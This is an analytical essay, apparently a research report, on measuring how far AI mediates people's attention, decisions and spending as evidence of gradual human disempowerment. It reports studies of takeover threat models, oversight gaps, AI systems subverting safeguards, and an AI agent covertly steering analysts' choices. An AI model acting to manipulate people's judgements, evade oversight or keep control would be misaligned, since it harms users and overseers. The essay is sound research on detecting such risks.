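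Counting only AI that people choose to use, such as chatbots, is practical because people usually know when they have opened a chatbot, and a browser log can identify the site. This narrow boundary also covers the kind of AI whose use has grown fastest since 2022. But it leaves out a great deal of filtering that AI systems do without being asked, and it is hard to see why their judgement should matter less for that reason. Although a feed replaces the judgement of newspaper editors rather than the reader's own, an AI system has still taken over a job that people used to do, and the argument for gradual disempowerment is about such replacements.

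The wide boundary needs a limit too. For a survey paid for by Samsung, Talker Research asked about phone features that included weather alerts, autocorrect and automatic screen brightness. Brightness affects how easily someone can read a page but not which page they read. Researchers could ignore the label "AI" and ask whether the system helped determine what the person looked at or chose:

| Feature | Does it count? | Reason |
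|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | Yes | It selects the posts a person sees |
| AI search summary | Yes | It condenses the sources and affects which ones people open |
| Suggested reply | Yes, if the person sends or adapts it | It supplies the content of the message |
| Navigation app | Yes, if the person follows the route | It recommends one route over others |
| Smart thermostat | Yes, though the decision is minor | It sets the temperature itself |
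| Autocorrect | Usually not | It fixes the spelling of a word the person has already chosen |
| Screen brightness | No | It has no bearing on what the person reads |

Some of these judgments are debatable. A person might reject a suggested reply and still write something closer to it than they otherwise would have, and a log of accepted suggestions would not show this influence. Researchers can make such disagreements matter less by publishing separate figures for each feature, so that readers who would not count thermostats can leave them out.

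### What search summaries do to clicking

AI search summaries are the most useful test of the boundary, because they are common and researchers have measured their effects. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults say they read them. Reading a summary is different from coming across one. In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% said they came across summaries at least sometimes, and 13% were not sure how often they did.

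In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used Pew's browsing panel to study what people did after a Google search. About 18% of the panel's Google searches in March 2025 produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

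These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and wording of the search and for differences between people. Even so, Google may show summaries mainly for questions people can settle without opening a page. The researchers also checked which results pages had summaries by reloading them in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

An experiment avoids both problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's summaries and moved the other results up. On searches where Google would have shown a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 among people who did not. Searches that ended without a click were 33% more common among those who saw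 the summary. Agarwal (2026) reports the two effects as 39.8% and 34.5% in a later version of the results.

The summaries changed what people looked at, so they count as mediation by the test in the table. But people who lost them were just as satisfied with their searches, and most did not work out what the study had changed. The extension sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode for every search. That group did notice, and many dropped out or installed other extensions to get around it. People may object when an AI system replaces their search page but barely notice when it adds a summary at the top.

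The effect was concentrated in searches where the summary appeared at the top of the page. Perhaps people read the summary and needed nothing more, or perhaps the summary pushed the other results out of sight. If position alone matters, a summary can affect what people read even when they skip it, and counting only the 60% who say they read summaries would miss some of the people affected.

### A fall of 38% or a fall of 5%

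Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how the same feature affected visits to websites. Google introduced summaries to all American users in May 2024 but did not make them standard in the European Union until 2025. They compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same for French. After May 2024, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

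The gap between 38% and 5% comes largely from the denominator. The 38% is a fall in clicks on pages where Google had a summary to show. The 5% is a fall in all search visits to English Wikipedia, including visits from other countries, from other search engines and from searches without a summary. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google has about 90% of the world's search market. Summaries appeared for 42% of searches in the experiment, so the expected fall is:

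0.40 × 0.90 × 0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 6%

This is close to the actual fall, though partly by luck, because the 42% comes from early 2026 and Google showed summaries less often in 2024. Using the 18% from Pew's panel instead gives an expected fall of about 2.5%. Wikipedia may be easier to replace with a summary than most sites, since its articles mainly supply facts.

Dividing by waking time would make AI's share look tiny. If someone reads an AI summary for 20 seconds instead of an article for four minutes, AI has mediated all the time they spent finding the answer but only 0.03% of their waking day.

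### Using AI without counting it

Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on whether the question names the product. Of the 3,975 American adults Gallup (2025) surveyed in late 2024, 36% said they had used a product with AI in the past week, but 99% had used at least one of six common products that contain it. Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, reports this as 64% of Americans not realising that they use AI. But some of them might know that software picks their films and not think of watching a film as using AI.

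Talker Research found a similar gap on phones. Of its 2,000 respondents, 51% did not think they used AI on their phone, but after seeing a list of features, 86% reported using common AI tools every day. Samsung sells phones with these features, so it had an interest in a long list, and some of the items would not count as helping to determine what a person looks at or chooses.

The wide count of AI use was already high five years before ChatGPT. In autumn 2017, Gallup found that 85% of American adults used at least one of six products with elements of AI. Of those surveyed, 84% used navigation apps, 72% used streaming services, and 47% used an assistant such as Siri on their phone.

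| What counts as AI | American adults who report it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, streaming or one of four other products | 85% | September–October 2017 |
| At least one of six common products with AI | 99% | November–December 2024 |
| ChatGPT | 44% | February 2026 |
| Any chatbot | 49% | February 2026 |
| AI summaries in search results | 60% | February 2026 |

If the share of people who use AI starts at 85%, it can rise by at most 15 points, however much AI spreads. For comparison, 18% of adults told Pew in July 2023 that they had ever used ChatGPT, and 44% said in February 2026 that they used it. The wide boundary is of little use for counting users, but it can still work for counting minutes and decisions, which are far below their ceiling. Someone who used a navigation app once a week in 2017 and now follows it on every drive would count as one user in both years, but the number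 of routes the app chose would be much higher now.

### How many decisions people make in a day

Waking time is a sound denominator for attention, but nobody has a reliable count of daily decisions. In the American Medical Association's *What doctors want patients to know about decision fatigue*, a doctor puts the average at over 35,000 a day. Over 16 waking hours, that would be one decision every 1.6 seconds, which seems implausible.

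Surveys give far lower totals. In the talk *How to make choosing easier*, Iyengar reports that more than 2,000 Americans estimated they made about 70 choices a day on average. Iyengar also describes a study in which researchers followed chief executives for a week and recorded about 139 tasks per executive. Each task involved many smaller choices, so even trained observers had to decide how finely to divide the work.

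The best-known estimate covers only food. Wansink and Sobal (2007), in *Mindless Eating*, claimed that people make more than 200 food decisions a day and overlook most of them. In their 2006 working paper, 139 adults first estimated how many decisions about food and drink they made in a day, averaging 14.76. They then answered 18 narrower questions, six each about snacks, meals and drinks, and the combined answers came to 219 decisions. The paper labels the separate averages for snacks, meals and drinks "actual", although they also came from people's estimates. Those averages add up to about 231, not 219, and the paper does not explain the difference.

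*The myth of 200 daily food decisions*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the published version's figures, which are slightly different. The 154 participants first estimated that they made an average of 14.4 daily food decisions. They then estimated how many decisions they made about when, what, how much, where and with whom to eat at a typical meal. Wansink and Sobal multiplied these numbers by the meals, snacks and drinks each person had in a day and got an average of 226.7. They took the difference of 212.3 as a measure of "mindless" decisions.

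Multiplying the answers makes the total very sensitive to small changes in them. Someone who reports three decisions of each of the five kinds per meal, and 15 meals, snacks and drinks a day, gets a total of 225. With two decisions of each kind, the total would be 150. A single plan to have soup with a colleague at noon could also count as three decisions, about what to eat, when and with whom.

Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, reject the conclusion and attribute the gap to the *subadditivity effect*, in which people give a higher total when they estimate the parts separately than when they estimate the whole. Wansink later lost his academic post and had 18 papers retracted, but his paper on food decisions was not among them, and the critique concerns its design, not misconduct.

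Wansink and Sobal had a reasonable argument for the narrower questions. People may forget decisions that led to nothing, such as standing in front of a vending machine and walking away, and a specific question could remind them, so some of the increase may well be real. But nobody observed what the participants did, so we can't tell how much of it came from better memory and how much from splitting the question. The two surveys also can't be reconciled, since 227 decisions about food is more than three times the 70 choices Americans reported for everything.

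Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI. If they ask one broad question about all of a person's decisions, but ask separately whether AI helped with shopping, travel, food, messages and work, they will inflate the numerator but not the denominator. The measured share of decisions involving AI could even exceed 100%. To avoid this, researchers need to use the same list of decisions for both numbers.

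Claassen and colleagues point out that theories of decision-making offer limited guidance on what to count. A person's own sense of what counts as a decision may also change with practice. In *What Do Physicians Believe About the Way Decisions Are Made*, a small pilot study, the least expert physicians reported an average of 38.5 decisions and the most expert reported 23.7. Experts may make fewer decisions, or they may no longer notice the routine ones. If AI makes more of life feel routine, people could list fewer decisions each year, which would change the mediation share even if AI's role stayed the same.

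A fixed list of choices would be more stable. Researchers could list, say, 100 common kinds of choice, from what to eat to whether to see a doctor, and ask people which ones they faced yesterday and what part AI played in each. Statistics offices measure inflation similarly, using a set basket of goods. The list would not measure the true number of decisions in a day, but researchers could ask about the same choices every year. They would have to update it occasionally, as statisticians update the basket.

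### The weighted share

A list still gives a sandwich the same importance as surgery. Researchers can correct this by giving each choice a weight:

weighted share = sum of (weight × degree of mediation) ÷ sum of weights

The degree of mediation is 0 if AI played no part in a choice and 1 if an AI system made it. Filtering and advice could score in between. If every AI-mediated choice scores 1, the formula gives the plain share of choices, minutes or dollars that involved AI.

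Suppose a man is awake for 960 minutes and spends 48 of them with AI: 32 on a ranked feed, 12 with a chatbot and 4 instructing an agent. In the evening he lists 40 choices he made that day. AI mediated ten of them: five articles he picked from the feed, four small questions on which he took the chatbot's advice, and a trip that the agent chose and booked. He spent $2,000 that day, $1,500 of it on the trip, and AI had no part in how he spent the other $500.

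AI mediated 5% of his day (48 of 960 minutes), 25% of his choices (10 of 40), and 75% of the money ($1,500 of $2,000).

Two more weights, reversibility and importance, need further assumptions. For reversibility, choices he can't easily undo get a weight of 10 and the others get 1. Only the non-refundable trip and having a tooth out are hard to undo. The weights add up to 58, of which the AI-mediated choices account for 19. For importance, he rates every choice from 1 to 10. He gives a 6 to the trip and to six choices about his health, family and job that did not involve AI, and a 1 to everything else. The ratings add up to 75, of which the AI-mediated choices account for 15.

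| Weight | AI-mediated share | Share without the feed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5% | 1.7% | How much of his waking time involved AI? |
| Number | 25% | 12.5% | How often did AI play a part when he chose something? |
| Money | 75% | 75% | How much of his spending did AI influence? |
| Reversibility | 33% | 24% | How large a part did AI play in what he can't undo? |
| His own rating | 20% | 13% | How large a part did AI play in what matters to him? |

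All of these figures are correct and describe the same day. Leaving out the feed cuts the share of time by two-thirds but does not change the share of money.

Scores for the degree of mediation would change the results again. If filtering scores 0.25, advice 0.5 and a choice made by AI 1, the share by number falls from 25% to 11%:

(5 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 40 ≈ 11%

With scores of 0.1 for filtering and 0.3 for advice, the result would be 7%. There is no evidence for either set of scores, so researchers who use them should also publish how many choices AI filtered, how many it advised on and how many it made.

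### Choosing a weight

*Time* is the easiest weight to measure, and it suits feeds and chatbots. But it understates the effect of tasks a person delegates. The man spent only four minutes with the agent, yet they settled three-quarters of his spending. Accuracy also depends on how time is recorded. A diary that lists only the main activity would miss the feed if he scrolled through it while watching television.

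*Number* needs no judgement about which choices matter, which is also its weakness. Five articles count for five times as much as the trip.

*Money* has a natural unit, and bank records could supply the total. But it leaves out choices that cost nothing, such as whether to apologise to a brother, and one large purchase can dominate the total. If the man spent $5,000 that month and left no other purchase to AI, his monthly share would be 30%, not 75%. Money also gives rich people more weight in a national figure. Suppose one person spends $10,000 with AI influencing 10% of it, and another spends $1,000 with AI influencing 80%. The share of their combined spending is 16%, which is the better figure for studying markets, but the average of their two shares is 45%, which is better for studying people.

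Weighting decisions by *reversibility* gives more weight to those whose mistakes people would have to live with. People seem able to answer questions about reversibility, since the physicians in the pilot study called between 54% and 59% of their decisions reversible, with no significant difference by expertise. But people may find out only later that a choice was hard to undo. The size of the weight is also arbitrary. If the man's two irreversible choices had a weight of 100 instead of 10, the AI-mediated share would rise from 33% to 46%.

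*The person's own rating* is probably the best weight for decisions. It covers choices that cost nothing, and it fits the Max Planck researchers' advice to focus on the decisions most relevant to a person's goals. In their example, choosing salad over pasta is a key decision for someone who wants to lose weight, while someone trying to eat more sustainably might care more about avoiding meat.

One person's rating of 6 may be another's 9, although dividing by each person's total removes some of that difference. People may also rate a choice as less important because an agent made it effortless. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking for ratings before they mention AI. The man also can't rate what he never knew about, such as articles the feed did not show him or a loan offer that a bank's software withheld.

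### One instruction, hundreds of choices

The man counted his trip as one choice. To arrange it, the agent might have compared dates, airports, airlines, seats, hotels and insurance, and discarded hundreds of options. If researchers count 400 small choices by the agent instead of one, AI mediated 409 of 439 choices that day, and the share by number rises from 25% to 93%. The share rises even though he did nothing different, because the agent's log breaks its work into smaller choices than he does when he recalls his own.

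This is the 200-food-decisions problem, but now a machine does the splitting. The problem would get worse as agents take on longer tasks. Counting human prompts can just as easily produce an undercount, because the number of prompts falls as people hand over more of a task in each one.

One solution is to count only the choices the person would have made if they had arranged the trip themselves. If those were the dates, destination, airline, flight times, hotel, room, seats and insurance, the trip counts as eight choices, and AI mediated 17 of 47 choices, or 36%. Researchers would have to estimate the number of choices in a trip from people who still book their own, and there may be fewer of those people each year.

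Measuring decisions by the money or time a person spends on them avoids the difficulty, since the trip costs $1,500 whether it counts as one choice or 400. Importance ratings avoid it only if people rate the trip as a whole. If they rate the airline, the hotel and the seats separately, the ratings will probably add up to more than they would have given the whole trip, because of the subadditivity effect. Researchers who want more detail can have people rate the trip first and then divide that rating among its parts. A man who gave his trip a 6 might assign 3 to the destination, 2 to the hotel and 1 to everything else. If he picked the destination himself and left the rest to the agent, half of the trip's weight would count as AI-mediated, however many fares the agent compared.

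## Whether a growing share means people are losing control

Researchers could agree on what to count and still disagree about what the result means. Suppose the AI-mediated share of decisions, weighted by how much each matters to the person, rises from 10% to 40% in fifteen years. That could be an early sign of gradual disempowerment, or it could mean that people have found a good tool and use it often.

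### The case for treating the share as a warning

People delegate tasks to AI before they come to depend on it. AI can cause a family to forget how to manage its money, for example, only after managing that money for some time. A record of what people delegate could therefore show a change years before anyone loses a skill. That early notice would be valuable if *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is right that institutions will serve people less well once those institutions need people less.

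Each step toward dependence also tends to look harmless, as Benjamin Boudreaux stresses in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). Suppose a society hands AI 3% of its remaining human decisions each year. Few people would campaign against a 3% change, but after 20 years AI would be making 46% of the decisions. Only measurements repeated over many years would show the total change.

If people wait for proof of harm, it could be too late to take control back. Boudreaux gives three reasons. AI systems that held control would have to agree to return it. People might no longer have the expertise to use it. And removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

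*Who's in Charge?* suggests how personal use of AI could affect a whole society. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the people in those teams let AI distort their judgement, and the teams still outperform people working alone, more of the important work will reflect values that nobody holds. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a measure of personal use might also be evidence about institutions.

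These arguments make a rising share something to expect if people are losing control. They don't make it strong evidence, because the share would probably rise in a good future too. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that people are losing control at 20%. She expects the share to rise in 95% of cases where they are, and in 80% of cases where they aren't. Once she has seen it rise, she should update to:

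(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

If the share had stayed flat, the same calculation would have given 6%. With these numbers, a flat share is much stronger evidence against a loss of control than a growing share is for one.

A low mediation share is reassuring only if the measure covers the right decisions. A warehouse worker who loses his job to machines and never uses a chatbot has a low share, but he has lost the bargaining power that came from being needed. To detect this loss, researchers would have to count the decisions that firms and governments make about people as well as the ones people make for themselves.

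### The same rise with and without control

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the central objection that figures on AI adoption mix empowering uses with disempowering ones. Many people would welcome a rise in adoption because AI was doing so much valuable work for them. The post suggests supplementing the figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

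Suppose a teacher spends 20 hours each spring on her tax return. One year she gives the forms to an AI agent, spends two hours checking its work, and uses the other 18 to campaign for a bus route through her town. The agent makes dozens of small choices about deductions that she used to make, so her mediation share goes up, even though she now has more say in how her town is run.

Her neighbour also delegates his tax forms and spends the time he saves on a feed that an AI system ranks. When the town votes on the bus route, he asks a chatbot which side to take and follows its answer. The share of his attention and decisions that AI mediates has also risen, and he has less influence over the town than before.

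A few years later, the tax office starts accepting returns only from approved agents. The teacher's share doesn't change, because she was already using one. But she can no longer stop using an agent, and she has lost much of her power to argue when it gets something wrong. So a person can lose control without any change in the share, just as the share can rise when she gains control.

*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes disempowerment from several things that resemble it, including deference. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let somebody else decide. By the paper's definition, deference disempowers people only if it distorts their beliefs, value judgements or actions. A change in behaviour isn't disempowering in itself either, because most technology changes what people do.

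Losing a skill is a third case. According to the paper, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but hasn't lost any power. The loss matters only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge what is important or act on it.

People can also be disempowered while keeping all their abilities. In the paper's example, a resident who values a forest is short of time, so she has an AI system write her public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates her position. She could have written a better one herself. That single comment would barely affect her mediation share.

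This definition fits one person in one situation better than it fits a whole society. A sailor with GPS may be no worse off for having forgotten how to navigate by the stars, but if every sailor in a merchant fleet has forgotten, the fleet depends on whoever runs the satellites. The paper describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than the kind of disempowerment it measures.

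People who worry about gradual disempowerment accept that this problem is unsolved. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Kulveit and colleagues say research should prioritize distinguishing AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. They also want to know where the tipping points are. A mediation share of 40% can't be interpreted without knowing what tends to happen at that level.

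### Who can settle an outcome

Moon and Boudreaux avoid the problem by measuring control directly, at least for groups. They use decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle an outcome. Under the standard definition in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), a group is decisive only if it can settle the choice between every pair of options. A *minimal* coalition is a decisive group that would stop being decisive if any member left.

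RAND's three metrics are how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose a panel of three decides on small-business loans by majority vote, and a bank gradually brings in AI:

| Who is on the panel | Decisive coalitions | Made up only of people | Minimal coalitions | Loans involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 4 | 4 | Any two people | 0% |
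| Two people, one AI system | 4 | 1 | Any two members | 100% |
| One person, two AI systems | 4 | 0 | Any two members | 100% |
| Two people, one AI system whose vote is final | 4 | 0 | The AI system alone | 100% |

The mediation share is 100% once any AI system joins the panel, but the coalitions that can win a vote keep changing. With one AI system on the panel, the two people can still overrule it whenever they agree. With two, the remaining person can't win without the support of at least one of them, and if they are copies of the same model, they may nearly always vote together. In the last row, the AI system settles every loan, however the people vote.

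The last row is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call the end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A three-person jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all three jurors. Researchers therefore have to look at who is in the minimal coalitions as well as how many coalitions there are.

Counting decisive coalitions doesn't show who controls the agenda. Suppose the panel has three human members, but software picks 3 of 40 applications for them to discuss. All four decisive coalitions still consist only of humans, but the panel compares only 3 of the 780 possible pairs of applications. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle route, because people don't know about the options they never see.

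The model describes only the rules, but people may not use the power the rules give them. If one of the two human members always votes with the AI system, that pair decides every loan, even though the two people could overrule the AI system together. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, and such audits would need to cover how people actually vote.

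### Power over other people

RAND's coalitions show how power is divided between people and AI systems, but AI can also shift power from some people to others. Suppose a booking company's agent chooses hotels for a million travellers, and the company alters the agent to favour hotels that pay it a commission. The travellers' mediation share stays the same, but the company now has more influence over where they stay.

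In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index to track such shifts. They start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, by which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The index would combine measures of the sources of an actor's power, the means of using it, its scope and its strength. They would use it to track differences between groups such as technology companies and civil society over time.

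The index has been designed, but it has no data yet. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys, interviews and focus groups with experts from the different groups. They also list common mistakes in measuring power, such as reducing it to a single number or to resources like money. Combining the indicators into an index clearly risks the first mistake. If companies gained power over what people buy and lost some over what they read, the total might not change, so the separate parts would be more useful than the total.

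Applying Dahl's definition also requires finding out what B would otherwise have done, which is the hardest practical problem. A traveller who books the hotel the agent favours might have chosen it anyway. Researchers could find out with an experiment that randomly varies which hotel the agent favours, but only the company could easily run one.

### Whether human approval is more than a formality

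A person who signs off on an AI system's decisions may be checking them carefully or not at all. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many.

The override rate is the easiest to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose a benefits officer reviews an AI system's recommendations and never overrides a correct one:

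override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those that the officer catches

If 10% of the recommendations are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, she overrides 8% of all recommendations. If her override rate then drops to 1.6%, the system may have improved until only 2% of its recommendations are wrong, while she still catches 80% of the errors. Or the system may be wrong as often as before, while she catches only 16% of the errors. The first explanation is good news and the second is alarming, but the override rate alone can't show which is true.

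*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes distinguishing careful overseers from careless ones by slipping in cases they ought to flag. Of 50 recommendations that managers know to be wrong, a careful officer would catch about 40 and a careless one about 8. Airports could test screeners in much the same way by putting fake weapons in luggage.

According to a reply to the post, such tests mostly cover the failures people already expect. They also miss failures caused by the institution. An officer may notice a mistake and keep quiet because she would be liable if she were wrong, or she may report it to a department that takes months to respond.

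Planted errors don't work for questions that have more than one defensible answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues used such questions in their experiment, where professional analysts mostly followed an AI agent whose preferences depended on a coin flip. Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

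An auditor who interviewed these analysts would have found them competent and able to explain every choice. Asking for reasons is a common way to test whether someone has really made a decision, but here it would not have revealed the coin flip's influence. Some of the analysts may have been persuaded by good arguments, which is a legitimate way to decide.

AI companies face the same problem in their own laboratories, where AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for this work, including how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often they subvert instructions or safeguards. Several of the metrics are meant to show the *oversight gap*:

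oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose an AI company's systems make 1,000 code changes a week that need careful review, and the staff review 900 of them. A year later, 5,000 changes a week need review. With this fivefold increase in AI work, the number left unreviewed rises from 100 to 1,000 if the staff review 4,000, but falls to 50 if better monitoring tools let them review 4,950.

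Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They would be seriously concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also found more defects in its work. Either trend alone could be harmless. A hospital or a court could apply the same reasoning and track its own oversight gap. But somebody has to decide how much oversight is needed, and people who want to move fast will usually say that less is needed.

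### What users' reactions show

The evidence suggests that many people wouldn't complain if they were losing control. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to other conversations, whether the potential distortion was to their beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The researchers also tested a *preference model*, which AI companies use during training to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes rated the more disempowering reply higher. A company that trains its assistant to please users could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

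The finding means that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that they are still in control, but high ratings don't prove that anything went wrong. The researchers acknowledge that people may have a lasting preference for deferring to AI. Someone who gives a thumbs up to an apology written for them may be glad of it for years.

People seem less content when they look at their AI use as a whole. Of the 52 data donors in *LLMs as Oracles*, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 4 said they used it less than they would like. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for judgements, and 7 said they would use AI more.

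The sample is small, so the true share of similar users who want to use AI less could easily be 31% or 58% rather than 44%. The donors had also just seen charts of how often they asked AI what to think or do, which may have made them feel guilty. Still, the question they answered is a good one for a national survey. If the mediation share and the proportion of people who want to use AI less rose together for ten years, it would be much harder to argue that people had simply chosen to delegate more.

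Anthropic's survey offers some evidence against a loss of control. It linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used Claude. People who more often gave Claude whole tasks with little further input were more optimistic about AI's effect on their work over the next year, including their pay, job security, chance of finding a new job, sense of meaning, human contact and autonomy. They were also more likely to say that AI was making their skills more valuable, and they reported learning as much as other users.

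Enthusiasts may be more willing both to delegate to AI and to predict that it will turn out well. Anthropic found similar results after controlling for how long people had used Claude, which is somewhat reassuring, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. The sample also excluded infrequent users, and about 30% of it worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. People whose employers had replaced them with AI would have been less likely to take part.

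Gradual disempowerment could still happen even if the optimists are right about themselves. In an office of ten people, the first to automate most of her work may get a promotion. Once all ten have done so, the firm may need only four of them. Anthropic's respondents seem to expect something like this, since they worried more about other people's jobs than their own. Over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

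### Taking the AI away

A more direct test of dependence is to remove the AI and see how people do. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

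A drop of six percentage points is large for doctors with years of experience, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload between the two periods could have contributed to the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention because they were used to a system that would alert them. If so, the effect might wear off quickly if the AI were permanently removed.

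An experiment in Turkish high schools gives stronger evidence about cause. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had received hints scored about the same.

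Both groups with AI had it for the same practice sessions, so a measure based on access or time would have been the same for both. The difference in how much they learned came from the chatbot's design. This supports the objection that a mediation share doesn't separate good uses from bad ones. It also supports the case for a warning, since students who were doing better with AI had no obvious reason to suspect that they were learning less.

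Withdrawal tests show what people can do alone, which is only part of what matters to them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines disempowerment more broadly, as a difference between two lives:

disempowerment = what the person could have attained without the AI adviser − what they can expect to attain after dealing with it

The paper measures both against the goals the person had at the start. Suppose the teacher could have achieved 60% of what she wanted without AI and can now expect to achieve 75%. Her disempowerment is −15 points, so the adviser has empowered her, even if she would do badly in a withdrawal test. If she comes to rely on the adviser and it then steers her toward its maker's interests, the share she can expect to achieve might fall to 45%, and her disempowerment would be 15 points.

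Nobody can observe the life a person would have had without AI, so researchers could only estimate the index by comparing groups. The paper also leaves out the possibility that the AI adviser changes a person's goals. Someone who gradually comes to want whatever the AI system recommends would report getting everything she wanted, even though hers may be the most worrying case.

### When a rising share would be evidence of lost control

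*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People can routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back, which could happen even while they are numerous and prosperous.

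That suggests four things to check alongside the share:

| What to check | How to test it | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Have staff run a service without AI for a week | It takes much longer each year, or they can't do it |
| Retained skill | Give people the task, or a faulty AI answer, to handle alone | They can no longer do the task or spot the fault |
| Real alternatives | Try to get the same service from a person or a rival company | It costs far more or doesn't exist |
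| Outcomes that follow people's wishes | Compare decisions before and after people vote for a change | The decisions stay the same |

Suppose the share of a city's housing decisions that AI makes rises from 20% to 80%. Staff work without the AI for one week each year, and during that week they take 6 days to process a claim instead of the usual 5. When voters elect a council that promises to house more families, the share of homes that go to families rises from 30% to 45%. The city has delegated most of these decisions but still controls the result. If the week without AI instead delayed claims by 40 days, and the share of homes going to families rose only to 31%, those results would be evidence that the city had lost control, even though AI made the same 80% of decisions.

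The four don't matter equally. Losing a skill is tolerable if other people still have it and can help, as mechanics do for most people whose cars need repair. It becomes dangerous when nearly everyone loses the skill at once, because then nobody can help. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping some expertise and institutional knowledge even when AI makes them seem unnecessary.

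It is easy to overestimate how freely people can stop using AI. One of the data donors for *LLMs as Oracles* wrote that using it was "kind of unavoidable" at work. If every competing firm uses AI, an employee who gives it up may lose their job, and a firm that gives it up may lose its customers. A survey could ask people what they would lose by not using AI for a month. If those losses grew over time, that would be a sign of dependence, even if people had no wish to stop.

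Outcomes are the most important check and the hardest to interpret. An election result may have no effect for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a lack of money. Outcomes could also match people's wishes because AI shaped those wishes. Researchers could partly guard against this by recording what people want before an AI system is introduced, or by comparing what its users want with what people who seldom use it want. People also change their minds for good reasons, so a change in what they want would not by itself show that they had lost control.

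A rising share would therefore help researchers decide where to look for a loss of control. If the share rose quickly in tax advice and slowly in medicine, researchers with a limited budget could run their withdrawal tests on tax advisers first.

### If the share became a target

Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. A government worried about the mediation share might cap it, and organisations would then have a reason to lower the number without changing how they make decisions.

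Suppose an AI system makes 600 of an office's 1,000 monthly decisions, and the government caps the system's share at 35%. The office could pay a clerk to click "approve" on 400 of the 600 and report them as human decisions, cutting the AI system's share to 20%. Or it could split each of the 400 decisions that people make into three smaller ones, so that the AI system makes 600 of 1,800 decisions, or 33%. A rule about coalitions could fail in the same way. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes areas, but an organisation could meet them by appointing people who always agree with the machine.

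A cap on the share could do harm even if everyone obeyed it honestly. A hospital might switch off a system that finds tumours and keep one that writes its letters, because both count equally toward the limit. There could also be pressure to raise the share, since companies that sell AI and governments that want to look modern have reasons to celebrate adoption. A figure intended as a warning could then be used as a measure of progress.

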